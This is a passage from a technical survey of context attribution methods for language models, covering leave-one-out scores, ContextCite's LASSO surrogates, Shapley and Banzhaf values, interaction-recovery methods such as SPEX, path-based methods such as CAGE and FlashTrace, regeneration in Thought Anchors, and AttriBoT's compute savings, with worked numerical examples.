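The conversion in step 4 matters because a linear formula can produce any number, while a probability must be between 0 and 1. The scores are therefore in log-odds. A rise in probability from 0.94 to 0.95 is an increase of 0.19 in log-odds but only 0.01 in log-probability.

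The fitting in step 6 uses LASSO, a form of regression that adds a penalty for large weights:

minimize (1/2m) Σ_j ( y_j − b − Σ_i w_i x_ij )² + λ Σ_i |w_i|

Here m is the number of runs, y_j is the log-odds in run j, and x_ij is 1 if source i was present in run j and 0 otherwise. The intercept b is the predicted log-odds for an empty context, and w_i is the weight of source i. The penalty strength is λ, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues set to 0.01. The penalty pushes the weights of unimportant sources to exactly zero.

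In one ContextCite example, Llama-3-8B answers a question about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences. ContextCite needed 32 random subsets of the context, compared with 99 runs for leave-one-out. Two sentences were mainly responsible for the response, and the results fell into four clusters according to which of the two were present. The effect of removing both was nearly the sum of the effects of removing each one alone, so ContextCite's linear formula fitted well.

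Ordinary regression would need at least 99 runs to determine 98 weights and an intercept. LASSO can use fewer when most of the true weights are zero, because the number of runs it needs grows roughly with k log(n), where k of the n sources matter. Adding irrelevant sentences to a long document therefore requires few extra runs, but a statement that draws on many sentences requires more.

The resulting weights apply to one example. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) point out in *Learning to Attribute with Attention* that a new prompt has different sources and requires a new surrogate with its own runs.

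#### How many sources matter

To check that few sources matter, Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 1,000 examples from each of two datasets, one of news articles to summarize and one of questions about Wikipedia pages. The contexts average 32 and 103 sentences, respectively. For each sentence that Llama-3-8B wrote, they removed each source individually and counted it as relevant if its removal changed the sentence's probability by a factor of at least two. The number of relevant sources was often small, even in long contexts.

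This count can miss duplicated sources because it is based on removing one source at a time. Neither of the two reports about the bridge would be classed as relevant, since removing one changes the probability by a factor of only 1.01. The finding supports sparse surrogates for contexts where each fact appears once, but the count could greatly understate the number of useful sources in search results that repeat one another.

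#### Where the linear formula fails

A linear formula gives each source the same effect whichever other sources are present, so it cannot represent an interaction. The table shows the best linear fit to the log-odds in the two examples, using all four combinations as data and no penalty.

| Sources present | "March": actual | "March": fitted | "attic": actual | "attic": fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
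| Both | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| One | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The formula predicts that removing one report would lower the probability of "March" from 0.99 to 0.80, but the probability hardly changes. It also predicts that one sentence about the key gives the model some chance of answering correctly, but the model does no better with one sentence than with none.

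Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect linearity to fail when many sources contain the same information. They recommend holding out a few runs and checking whether the surrogate predicts them. Liaw and colleagues warn that surrogates have no formal guarantees of accuracy and can fail when pieces of the context interact. The problem may be worse for smaller sources. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues used words as sources, the surrogate predicted the effects of removals less well, perhaps because words depend on one another more than sentences do, or because more of them matter.

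### What random subsets average over

When each source has a one-half chance of being present, every subset is equally likely. Without the LASSO penalty, and with enough runs, a source's weight would then equal its average marginal effect over all subsets of the other sources. This average is the Banzhaf value, another measure from game theory. *Kernel Banzhaf* (2024) proves that Banzhaf values are the exact solution of a linear regression over all subsets. ContextCite's scores therefore estimate Banzhaf values for the log-odds, and the penalty shrinks these estimates towards zero.

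Shapley values give each subset size the same total weight, while Banzhaf values give each individual subset the same weight. Most subsets of a large set contain about half of its members, so Banzhaf values mostly measure a sentence's effect when about half of the context is missing. For 98 sentences, about 95% of random subsets contain between 39 and 59 of them. A leave-one-out score measures the effect of removing one sentence from the full context.

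With two sources, the Shapley and Banzhaf values are equal, but with more they can differ widely. Suppose five sources have a total effect of 3.2, and either any one of them is enough to produce it or all five are necessary. In both cases, each source has a Shapley value of 0.64 and a Banzhaf value of 0.2.

| Score for each source | Any one is enough | All five are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 3.2 |
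| Shapley value | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Banzhaf value | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Each source's Banzhaf value is low because the source has an effect in only one of the 16 combinations of the other four. The five values add up to 1.0, less than a third of the total effect.

Sampling makes the problem worse because the runs may never remove every copy of a fact at once. If five sources repeat a fact and each source has a 50% chance of being kept in a run, all five are removed in one run out of 32 on average. There is a 36% chance that this never happens in 32 runs, and the results would then contain no evidence that the fact mattered. A user who suspects repetition can group similar passages into one source before starting, or increase the number of runs.

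Averaging over contexts with about half their sources removed still works well in practice for finding important sources. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that removing ContextCite's top-ranked sources lowered the response's probability more than removing Kernel SHAP's, especially when both methods had few runs. This favours ContextCite for ranking sources when runs are limited, but the test didn't measure how accurately Kernel SHAP estimated Shapley values.

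### Recovering the interactions themselves

Some methods look for groups of sources that interact instead of averaging over them. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the film review "Her acting never fails to impress". Masking "never" changes the predicted sentiment from positive to negative. Both "never" and "fails" get positive scores when words are scored individually, while SPEX identifies the double negative as a unit.

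SPEX writes the model's output as a sum with one coefficient for every possible group of sources:

f(S) = Σ_T (−1)^|S∩T| F(T)

Here S is the set of sources present, and f(S) is the model's output for that set, such as the log-probability of the target. T runs over all groups of sources, including the empty one. The formula adds the coefficient F(T) if an even number of T's members are present and subtracts it if the number is odd. This is a Fourier transform for functions whose inputs are each either on or off.

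The coefficients distinguish the two examples, which Shapley values could not do. For log-probabilities, the coefficient of each single source is nearly the same in both examples, at −0.74 for the bridge and −0.72 for the key. The coefficient of the pair differs in sign, at −0.73 for the bridge and 0.72 for the key. Multiplying the single-source coefficients by −2 gives the Banzhaf values.

A context of n sources has 2^n coefficients, so SPEX relies on two assumptions. Most coefficients must be close to zero, and the large ones must belong to small groups, usually of no more than five sources. The method then works as follows:

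1. Choose sets of masks that sort the coefficients into buckets. A calculation on the outputs gives the sum of the coefficients in each bucket, and because few coefficients are large, many buckets contain only one of them.
2. Repeat the runs with certain sources switched from present to absent and vice versa. Each such change flips the signs of some coefficients, depending on which sources their groups contain.
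3. Read the pattern of signs to identify the group. The masks follow an error-correcting code, of the kind used to send messages over noisy lines, so a few wrong signs don't prevent this.
4. Remove the identified coefficients from the other buckets, which may leave a single large coefficient in some of them, and decode again.

With 100 sources and groups of up to five, SPEX takes about 20,000 runs, far fewer than the 79 million possible groups. The number of runs grows with the logarithm of the number of sources, so 1,000 sources would take about 50% more. On long inputs, its formula predicted the effects of random removals up to 20% better than single-source scores did. In one question-answering prompt of 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction was among exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary.

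Kang and colleagues also tested GPT-4o mini on an altered trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people on the track. The model wrongly rejected the statement "You should not pull the lever" 92.1% of the time. SPEX found a negative interaction among both occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever", meaning their combination pushed the model away from the correct answer. Together these words resemble the original puzzle, so Kang and colleagues suspect the model overfitted to it.

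#### Using decision trees to save runs

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduced the number of runs about tenfold by adding a third assumption, that large interactions are hierarchical. If a group of three sources has a large coefficient, the pairs and single sources within it should usually have large ones too. Their method fits a collection of small decision trees to the outputs for random masks, then calculates the coefficients from the trees. Decision trees suit this structure because they split on one source at a time and build larger combinations from smaller ones. About 200 coefficients were enough to reproduce the trees' predictions on two of the datasets.

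To test the assumption, they listed the largest coefficients for 20 examples from each of two tasks. For each group on the list, they calculated what share of the groups formed by removing one member were also on the list. The average was above 80%. The tasks were sentiment classification and matching captions to images, so this is only indirect evidence about text generation.

The assumption holds even in the key example, where neither sentence has any effect without the other, because the coefficients for the single sentences are as large as the one for the pair. Difficult cases arise when a source raises the probability in half of the contexts and lowers it by as much in the other half. Butler and colleagues confirmed in simulations that their trees did badly when interactions were sparse but not hierarchical.

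The ProxySPEX experiments also used two Llama models with 8 billion parameters, one answering questions about articles of 64 to 128 sentences and the other answering questions about paragraphs of 256 to 512 words. With up to 8n log₂(n) runs for n sources, or about 5,300 for 100 sources, ProxySPEX predicted the effects of removals better than a LASSO surrogate, and its advantage grew with the number of runs. On both tasks, SPEX was worse than LASSO at finding the most influential sources because it had too few runs to work properly. Looking for interactions with too few runs can therefore give worse results than ignoring them.

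#### Evidence that interactions are sparse

Two later papers support the assumption that few interactions are large. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) extracted the interactions for 20 randomly chosen inputs and found that the vast majority were close to zero, across several models and datasets. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) plots a similar pattern for a dozen models, including Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B. Both papers divide each interaction's strength by the largest one for the same model and dataset, so one exceptionally strong interaction could make all the others look negligible. The second paper also gives a theoretical argument that few interactions are large, but the argument assumes that interactions among very many inputs have almost no effect.

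SPEX and ProxySPEX remove about half of the sources in a typical run, and both papers describe replacing them with a mask token. When the sources are words, this leaves a text full of gaps, and a strong interaction may partly reflect how the model responds to such unusual input.

### When the model already knows the answer

A fact in the model's weights acts like a second copy of the source, but editing the context can't remove it. Shapley values gave the two news reports credit because some subsets contain neither. If the model had learned the month in training, "March" might have a probability of 0.94 even with an empty context. The reports would then share only 0.01 of credit, however the method averaged over subsets.

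Trinh and colleagues studied this by controlling what information a model had learned. They fine-tuned three models (LLaMA3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B) on a collection of cybersecurity documents using LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights. They assembled 1,987 multiple-choice questions, each with six relevant passages, three from the fine-tuning documents and three from documents left out of the fine-tuning. GPT-4o joined each question's six passages into one continuous text without changing their content.

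They applied four attribution methods to each model. These were ContextCite, the leave-one-out approximation AttriBoT, TracLLM, which combines leave-one-out scores with a search through long contexts, and TokenShapley, which compares the model's hidden states. They evaluated the methods with four measures:

- whether the top-ranked passages were sufficient and necessary for the original model to answer correctly
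- whether the ranking stayed the same after fine-tuning
- the harmonic mean of these two results
- whether the scores revealed which passages came from the fine-tuning documents

Fine-tuning changed the passage rankings a great deal. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, agreement between the original and fine-tuned models ranged from 0.34 to 0.56. Two random rankings of six passages would score about 0.33 on average, so in several cases agreement was close to chance. TracLLM was usually the best at finding sufficient and necessary passages, but its rankings were among the least stable.

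After fine-tuning, scores fell for the three methods that use the response's log-probability, as we would expect if the model needs the passages less once it has learned their content. TokenShapley's scores changed only slightly.

Trinh and colleagues count the changed rankings as a failure, but a method that measures what a model relies on should give different scores when that reliance changes. Fine-tuning can also change a model in ways unrelated to the facts it learns. Repeating the comparison with a model fine-tuned on unrelated text would show how much of the change comes from overlapping knowledge.

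On the last measure, every method scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, at best 52%. The test used only questions that the fine-tuned model answered correctly without any passages and the original model did not. Since the fine-tuned model didn't need any of the six passages, removing one should have little effect, whether or not it came from the fine-tuning documents. The result shows that these scores can't be used to identify where the model's knowledge came from, but these questions made success very unlikely for removal-based methods.

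The experiment also provides evidence that passages in the context duplicate one another. With Qwen3-32B, the three passages that TracLLM ranked highest were enough to recover all of the accuracy gained from the full context, yet removing them lost only 44% of that gain. The lower-ranked passages could therefore provide more than half of the gain on their own, although they were not needed when the top three were present.

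### Interpreting a near-zero score

A leave-one-out score near zero is enough to justify deleting a single passage if the user wants the same output and leaves everything else unchanged. It doesn't justify deleting several low-scoring passages together, since they may be copies of one another. A passage can also score near zero and still support the answer, as the pandas documentation does.

Shapley and Banzhaf values average a source's effect over subsets of the context. A source that raises the output probability in some subsets and lowers it in others can therefore have a value near zero, even if removing it from the full context would change the probability a lot. So a near-zero value is weaker evidence than a near-zero leave-one-out score that a source can be deleted with little effect.

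When a source's leave-one-out score is near zero, measuring the target's probability with no sources and again with only that source can narrow down the reason.

| No sources | This source alone | Likely reason for the near-zero score |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | The source is irrelevant, or it needs a partner and has a copy elsewhere |
| Low | High | Other sources contain the same information |
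| High | High | The model can produce the answer without the context |

For the first news report about the bridge, the probabilities are 0.05 and 0.94, which correctly points to duplication.

If the model can answer without the context, a researcher can change the fact in the context, as in the test that replaces "Broncos" with "Panthers". If both reports are changed to say May and the model answers "May", the reports can override its training. This doesn't show how much the model relied on the reports when they agreed with what it already knew, because the reports and its training would then lead to the same answer.

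## Influence that passes through the model's own words

A passage in the prompt can also have a near-zero leave-one-out score because the model restated it before answering. Language models often restate facts this way, and they can use the restatement as easily as the original when generating later tokens. Deleting only the original then barely changes the answer's probability, even if the model would probably not have written the restatement without it.

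Suppose a prompt contains the sentence "The north door opens with code 7" and asks for the code, which is always a single digit. The model first writes "The code is 7" and then gives the answer, "7".

| Probability | With the sentence | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| The restatement is correct | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| The answer is right after a correct restatement | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| The answer is right after a wrong restatement | 0.30 | 0.02 |

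With the correct restatement fixed, removing the sentence lowers the answer's probability from 0.98 to 0.97, a leave-one-out score of 0.01. But without the sentence, the model can only guess the digit, so it usually writes the wrong restatement. Averaging over correct and wrong restatements gives

- with the sentence: 0.90 × 0.98 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.912
- without the sentence: 0.10 × 0.97 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 0.115

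The score is now log(0.912 / 0.115), or 2.07, about 200 times as large.

### Direct and total influence

The score of 0.01 measures direct influence, which is a source's effect on the target with the generated prefix held fixed. The score of 2.07 measures total influence, the effect when the model may also write a different prefix. For a prompt x, a source s_i, a target y and the prefix g* that the model actually wrote,

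direct(i) = log p(y | x, g*) − log p(y | x without s_i, g*)

total(i) = log Σ_g p(g | x) p(y | x, g) − log Σ_g p(g | x without s_i) p(y | x without s_i, g)

where g runs over every prefix the model could write.

Direct influence depends on which prefix the researcher holds fixed. If the model had written the wrong code, the sentence in the prompt would be the only remaining source of the correct code, and its direct influence on the correct answer would be log(0.30 / 0.02), or 2.71.

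We also can't subtract direct from total influence to find out how much passed through the restatement, because that amount depends on whether the sentence is still present when the model answers. Suppose we lower the chance of a correct restatement from 0.90 to 0.10. If the sentence is present when the model answers, the probability of a right answer falls by 0.544, from 0.912 to 0.368. If the sentence is missing, the probability falls by 0.760, from 0.875 to 0.115. The sentence and the restatement can each make up for the loss of the other, so they interact like the two news reports about the bridge.

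One way to capture influence on the restatement is to make the whole output the target, which takes only two runs. The probability of the restatement and the answer together falls from 0.90 × 0.98 to 0.10 × 0.97, for a score of 2.21. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also explains the log-probability of a complete, fixed response, and its scores can be negative as well as positive. But the score covers everything in the output. If the model mentions in passing that the north door is green, the sentence that gives the door's colour will score highly, although the answer doesn't depend on it.

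### The self-attribution fallacy

Nguyen's "self-attribution fallacy" is the mistake of reading scores on generated tokens as an explanation of how the prompt affected the output. In his example, a model summarizes a document and includes a false statement. The scores are concentrated on the words of the summary just before the error, so a user concludes that the document wasn't responsible. The scores may be correct about which tokens helped to predict the next one, but they don't show which part of the document led to the statement. The distinction affects whether to look for a fix in how the model generates text or in a passage of the document.

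To measure the problem, Nguyen applied Integrated Gradients to OLMoE's answers to the 120 questions described earlier. The scores were divided as follows:

| Part of the context | Share of attribution |
|---|---|
| Generated prefix | 29% |
| Question | 25% |
| System prompt (general instructions before the question) | 10% |
| Template tokens (markers that separate parts of the conversation) | 36% |

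Much of the template's share went to the start token, which acts as an attention sink. The prefix, which is the text the model had already written, received a larger share than the question even though the answers were at most 16 tokens long.

Nguyen then held the prefix fixed and calculated scores for the prompt alone. The new ranking of prompt tokens had a correlation of 0.63 with the old one, and about half of the top five tokens changed. Scoring the prompt alone prevents a user from mistaking the prefix's share for the prompt's, but it doesn't measure indirect influence. In the door example, the sentence with the code would still score 0.01. If the software converted the prompt's scores into percentages, even that 0.01 could look like a large share.

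Longer reasoning makes the problem worse. In *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen-3 8B on the task of finding several facts in a long text. They used AttnLRP, which passes relevance scores backwards through the network's layers. As the model's reasoning grew longer, the reasoning's share of the attribution rose from about 80% to over 90%.

Pan and colleagues also measured what share of the essential input tokens ranked in the top 10% of the input. This share fell from 26% when the model answered directly to below 10% when it reasoned first, no better than a random ranking. They left generated tokens out of the ranking, so the result can't be explained by reasoning tokens taking the top places.

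### Combining scores along paths

If a restatement depends on the prompt and the answer depends on the restatement, multiplying the two scores gives an estimate of the indirect influence. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* does this for every path through the generated text. Its method, CAGE, works with any attribution method that can score one generated step at a time:

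1. Split the prompt and the output into tokens or sentences.
2. For each generated unit, score every earlier unit, including those that the model wrote.
3. Set negative scores to zero.
4. Divide each generated unit's incoming scores by their sum, so that they add up to one.
5. For each path from a prompt unit to the target, multiply the scores along the path. Add up the products for all paths that start from the same prompt unit.

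If A is the matrix of scores after step 4, the combined scores are

Y = A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. A contains the direct connections, A² the paths with one intermediate unit, and so on. The sum is finite because every connection runs forwards in the text.

In the door example, suppose the sentence with the code has a score of 2.20 for its influence on the restatement, and the question has a score of 0.55. For influence on the answer, the scores are 0.01 for the sentence, 0.09 for the question and 0.40 for the restatement. Dividing each set of scores by its sum gives the following shares.

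| Unit being explained | Sentence with the code | Question | Restatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restatement | 0.80 | 0.20 | |
| Answer, direct | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.80 |
| Answer, all paths | 0.66 | 0.34 | |

The sentence's combined score is 0.02 + 0.80 × 0.80, or 0.66. The question looks nine times as important as the sentence if we count only direct scores, but the sentence is about twice as important when we include the indirect path.

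#### How much the paths help

The CAGE experiments used two Llama 3 and two Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and three kinds of task:

- In Facts, the prompt contains nine claims from Wikipedia and asks the model to list three. The attribution explains two of them.
- In Math, the model solves a word problem that has the words "Unrelated sentence." inserted between its sentences. The attribution explains the final sentence of the solution.
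- In MorehopQA, the model has to combine facts from a passage and then reason about them, for example by counting the letters in a film director's first name.

The researchers compared five attribution methods with and without CAGE. In one test on Math, they counted how many of the problem's original sentences received between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share of the attribution. CAGE improved this figure in 17 of 20 comparisons, by an average of 40% and at most 134%. The gains were largest for methods that replace parts of the text. The figure rose from 0.19 to 0.44 with sentence perturbation on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. It fell from 0.160 to 0.151 with Integrated Gradients on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

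The abstract's average gain of 40% comes from this test alone, which rewards equal shares even though a model may rely on some sentences more than others. Combining paths tends to spread attribution over more sentences, and that alone could raise the figure. A better test removed the highest-ranked sentences first and measured how quickly the output's probability fell. CAGE did better on it in all 120 comparisons, by an average of 11% on Facts and MorehopQA and 16% on Math.

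#### What the multiplication assumes

The division in step 4 keeps the products from growing too large. In a check on 100 MorehopQA examples with Qwen 3 8B, sentence perturbation without paths scored 0.241 on the removal test, where lower is better. CAGE lowered the score to 0.186 with the division and to 0.212 without it.

The division also discards the size of the scores. If the three scores for the answer had been 100 times smaller, CAGE would still have given 0.66 to the sentence with the code. The result is therefore a share of the credit and can't be converted into a change in probability. Because the shares add up to one across the prompt, none of the credit can go to what the model learned in training.

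A more serious assumption is that the target depends on the same part of an intermediate step that the source influenced. Suppose the model writes "According to Tuesday's email, the code is 7", and the reference to the email comes from a separate sentence in the prompt. That sentence strongly affects the wording of the restatement, and the restatement strongly affects the answer, so CAGE gives the sentence a high score. But without that sentence, the model would write "The code is 7" and give the same answer. Smaller units would help, because the answer depends on "7" and not on "Tuesday's email".

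This could also affect one of the paper's examples from a small version of Facts. The model listed claims 2, 3 and 5, and the attribution was computed for the last two. CAGE also credited claim 2, which the paper interprets as the model tracking what it had already listed to avoid repeating it. That is plausible, but any credit given to the first item in the model's list would pass back largely to claim 2, whatever the reason for that credit.

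#### Scoring every pair of steps

CAGE needs a score for every pair of connected units, but not a separate run for each pair. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, remove the units of the prompt and the reasoning one at a time, keeping the rest of the text fixed. Each run gives the probabilities of all the later tokens, so it measures the removed unit's effect on every later unit. With 10 prompt sentences and 144 generated ones, about 150 runs cover more than 11,000 pairs.

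Wei and colleagues fit a linear formula to these results but don't multiply scores along paths, so their scores measure direct influence. In four reasoning models, the prompt's importance relative to earlier generated text was highest for the first generated steps. It then fell, and rose again between roughly halfway and 80% of the way through the output. Wei and colleagues suggest the models go back to the question to check an answer, but they haven't yet tested this explanation.

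### Tracing paths inside the network

FlashTrace, the method that Pan and colleagues developed, follows paths using the network's internal vectors instead of removing text. At each layer, a token's vector is a sum of contributions from other tokens and parts of the network. If y is the vector and z is one contribution, its score is

max(0, ‖y‖ − ‖y − z‖)

where ‖y‖ is the sum of the absolute values of the vector's entries. The score is large if subtracting z makes the vector much smaller.

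FlashTrace first scores all earlier tokens for their contribution to the answer. It then makes a second pass with the reasoning tokens as the target, weighted by their scores from the first pass. Suppose the first pass gives 10% of the credit to the prompt and 90% to the reasoning, and the second gives the prompt 40% of the credit for the reasoning. The prompt's final share is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.40, or 46%. Further passes could trace the remaining 54%, but Pan and colleagues found one extra pass sufficient and used only one in their experiments.

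FlashTrace is fast because it adds up the attention weights of all the target tokens before calculating their contributions. For a target of 5,000 tokens, it took less than 20 seconds, while the fastest alternative took over 38 minutes. On MorehopQA, it took 0.72 seconds, compared with 11.2 seconds for tracing every token separately. Its results were 10% and 6% worse on two removal tests, a small loss given the time saved.

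The improvement was largest when a value passed through a chain of variables, as in "X is 5, Y equals X, Z equals Y". FlashTrace placed 51–76% of the essential tokens in the top 10%, compared with 1–6% for ordinary perturbation. Pan and colleagues emphasize that FlashTrace's scores measure how much information moves between tokens, not direct causal effects. Their removal tests are the evidence that the two are related.

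Researchers have since questioned whether a single extra pass is enough. In *Tracing the Evidence*, a study of models that reason about images, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that evidence can spread over many weak paths. In one picture, the important detail, a police officer's cap, ranked 164th of 176 image patches by direct score and 51st along the strongest path, but 2nd when they added up all the paths. They use nearly the same formula as CAGE, with an added factor that can reduce the weight of longer paths. Liang and colleagues also report outperforming FlashTrace by 5.67 to 24.33 percentage points at finding the relevant text in long prompts.

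### Letting the model write its reasoning again

Regeneration estimates total influence without multiplying scores. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, applied it to individual sentences of a model's reasoning:

1. Cut the reasoning just before a sentence, and let the model continue 100 times.
2. Keep only the continuations whose first sentence differs in meaning from the original.
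3. Generate 100 continuations that start after the original sentence.
4. Compare the final answers in the two groups, using KL divergence.

The model often repeats the original sentence in slightly different words. Step 2 filters out these continuations because they don't show what would happen without that sentence.

Their main experiments used a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model and ten difficult mathematics problems that it solved 25–75% of the time. For each problem, they analysed one correct and one incorrect solution, averaging 144 sentences. Sentences that made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step influenced the answer more than those that recalled facts or performed calculations.

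In a simpler test, the researchers interrupted the model after each sentence and made it answer at once. This time, calculations had the largest effect. An immediate answer can't benefit from a plan that the model has not yet carried out. In one problem, for example, the model had to find how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. It started towards the wrong answer, 20, and then decided to convert the number to decimal first, which eventually led to the correct answer, 19. Regeneration showed a sharp rise in accuracy at that decision, but the immediate answers did not.

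Bogdan and colleagues also blocked attention to each sentence and measured how this changed the predictions for later sentences, with the text itself held fixed. They describe this as measuring direct effects, and regeneration as measuring direct and indirect effects together. The average correlation between the two measures was 0.20, rising to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Indirect influence could explain both results, because only regeneration captures it and nearby sentences have less text between them to carry it. But sampling noise and the unnatural input created by blocking attention could also weaken the correlation, so it's unclear from this experiment how much of the difference between the measures comes from indirect influence.

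Regeneration can also underestimate a sentence's role in the original reasoning. If the model loses one route to an answer, it may find another, or correct a mistake. *Thought Anchors* acknowledges that its analysis doesn't fully deal with either possibility. A later paper, *Thought Branches* (2025), uses repeated resampling to measure how resilient a sentence is, since its content may reappear later in the reasoning after the sentence is removed once.

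### Path combination compared with regeneration

A researcher can explain how a prompt influenced an answer by deleting each source in turn and generating new outputs, or by keeping the original output and combining scores along paths. The table compares the two methods for 10 prompt sentences and an output of 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens, the average length in *Thought Anchors*. The comparison excludes prompt length and assumes 100 new outputs for each version of the prompt, all about as long as the original output.

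| | Path combination | Regeneration |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates | Each source's share of the credit for one particular output | The change in the answer's probability over all the outputs the model might write |
| Runs | About 155 scoring runs | 1,100 new outputs |
| Output tokens | About 0.65 million read | About 4.6 million generated |
| Sampling noise | None for a fixed output | A standard error of up to 0.05 for each probability |

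The difference in running time is larger than the token counts suggest, because a model can score all the tokens of an existing text in parallel but has to generate new ones one at a time. Regeneration takes even longer if the sources are reasoning sentences, since sampling 100 continuations from each of the 144 sentences would produce about 30 million tokens.

For large effects, 100 outputs are more than enough. In the door example, the probability of a right answer falls by 0.797, with a standard error of about 0.04. Small effects can require many more outputs, such as the 550 answers needed earlier to detect a drop from 0.80 to 0.75. Filtering also adds noise because it leaves fewer outputs. With the code in the prompt, only about 10 of 100 restatements would be wrong, so an estimate of the 0.30 chance of a right answer after a wrong restatement would have a standard error of about 0.14.

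A researcher can reduce the noise by sampling only the reasoning, then computing the exact probability of the original answer after each sample instead of recording whether the model gave it. In the door example, this cuts the number of samples needed for the same precision by about half with the sentence present and by about a fifth without it. The original answer still has to fit the new reasoning. If the model now writes numbers as words, "7" may have a low probability because the model is about to write "seven".

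## Getting scores with fewer model runs

Scoring a fixed output is cheaper than generating new ones, but leave-one-out still needs a run for every source. Liu and colleagues estimate the cost by counting arithmetic operations. A model with P parameters performs about 2P operations per token, one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. If the context has C sources of T tokens each, there are C runs, and each one processes the C − 1 sources that remain:

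operations ≈ 2PTC(C − 1)

For a model with 8 billion parameters and a context of 200 sentences of 25 tokens each, this gives 2 × 8 billion × 25 × 200 × 199, or about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations. That is 199 times as many as it takes to process the 5,000-token context once. The estimate leaves out the question, the answer, the original run on the full context, and the part of attention's computation that grows with length.

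Doubling the number of sentences in the context quadruples the compute, because there are twice as many runs and each is twice as long. Using single tokens as the sources in the same 5,000-token context would take 25 times as much compute as using sentences.

Liu and colleagues' method, AttriBoT, combines several ways to reduce this computation. The table applies their formulas to the example above, with a 1-billion-parameter model as the smaller model.

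| Method | Operations | Theoretical speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Exact leave-one-out | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ | 1 |
| Reusing cached keys and values | 8.0 × 10¹⁵ | 2 |
| Scoring 20 paragraphs first and keeping 3 | 1.9 × 10¹⁵ | 8.5 |
| Using the smaller model | 2.0 × 10¹⁵ | 8 |
| Using the smaller model, then re-scoring 10 sentences with the larger one | 2.0 × 10¹⁵ | 7.9 |
| Cache, paragraphs and smaller model together | 1.2 × 10¹⁴ | 136 |

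### Reusing the work before the removed source

In a causal model, later tokens can't affect earlier ones, so removing a sentence doesn't change the keys and values of the tokens before it. The software can store these during the run on the full context and reuse them, which halves the work on average. The saving ranges from nothing when the first sentence is removed to everything but the question and answer when the last is removed.

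In practice, the speed-up was about 1.6 instead of 2. Caching changes the scores only by small rounding errors, so there is little reason not to use it. It helps much less with the random subsets that ContextCite uses. If each source has a one-half chance of being absent, the first missing source is on average the second in the context, and the model has to reprocess everything after it.

### Scoring paragraphs before sentences

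AttriBoT can also score whole paragraphs first, by removing them one at a time, and keep only those with the highest scores. It then removes single sentences from a shortened context made up of those paragraphs. With 20 paragraphs of ten sentences, the first stage takes 20 runs on 190 sentences each. If three paragraphs remain, the second stage takes 30 runs on 29 sentences each. The model processes 4,670 sentences in total, compared with 39,800 when each sentence is removed from the full context.

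This works if low-scoring paragraphs contain no important sentences. The correlation of 0.97 mentioned earlier supports that assumption for question answering. The method can fail when the effects of sentences in the same paragraph cancel. If one sentence raises the answer's log-probability by 1.5 and another lowers it by 1.4, the paragraph may score about 0.1, and the method would discard both.

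### Using a smaller model

A smaller model from the same family can score the answer that the target model wrote. The smaller model doesn't have to be able to write the answer itself, but its probabilities must change in a similar way to the target model's when context is removed. Liu and colleagues tested this on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia pages. Sentence scores from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model had a correlation of 0.94 with those from an 8-billion-parameter model and 0.88 with those from a 1-billion-parameter model.

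The two models' scores are likely to differ when the larger model knows something the smaller one doesn't. Suppose a single report says the bridge opened in March. A large model that learned this in training might give "March" a probability of 0.95 with the report and 0.94 without it, for a score of 0.01. A small model that never learned it might give 0.95 with the report and 0.05 without it, for a score of 2.94. That score correctly measures the report's effect on the small model, but not its effect on the large model that wrote the answer. The choice of model family also matters. Liu and colleagues got somewhat worse results when they used Mistral 7B to approximate the large Llama model's scores.

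AttriBoT can correct some of these errors by using the small model only to choose the most promising sources, then re-scoring those with the large one. In the example above, re-scoring ten sentences adds about 2% to the compute needed for the small model's runs. On HotpotQA, where contexts averaged 41 sentences, the 8-billion-parameter model's top ten included 85% of the sentences that had exceptionally high scores for the 70-billion-parameter model, and re-scoring can't recover the other 15%.

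### Speed and accuracy of the combination

Combining these methods made attribution more than 300 times faster for the large models, so computing the scores took about a thirtieth as long as generating the answer.

To measure accuracy, Liu and colleagues used a statistical test to find the sources with exceptionally high exact scores. They then calculated mean average precision, which is highest when the approximate method ranks all of these sources above the others. AttriBoT was as accurate as ContextCite with a small fraction of the computation. However, the comparison favours AttriBoT because the exact scores were leave-one-out scores, while ContextCite estimates the average effect of a source when about half of the context is missing.

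Liu and colleagues report that a 300-fold speed-up lowered mean average precision by only 10%, but they measured precision against sentences that people had marked as important. The figure therefore reflects how well the scores find supporting evidence, which is closer to corroborative attribution. They also report that the approximations agreed more with the human annotations than with the target model's own scores, so the approximations lost more accuracy in describing the model itself.

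The contexts in these tests averaged between 1,249 and 4,116 tokens. Liu and colleagues shortened or excluded longer contexts because exact scores would have required too much computation, so their results don't show how accurate the approximations are for very long contexts, where saving computation matters most.

### Why duplicated sources are still a problem

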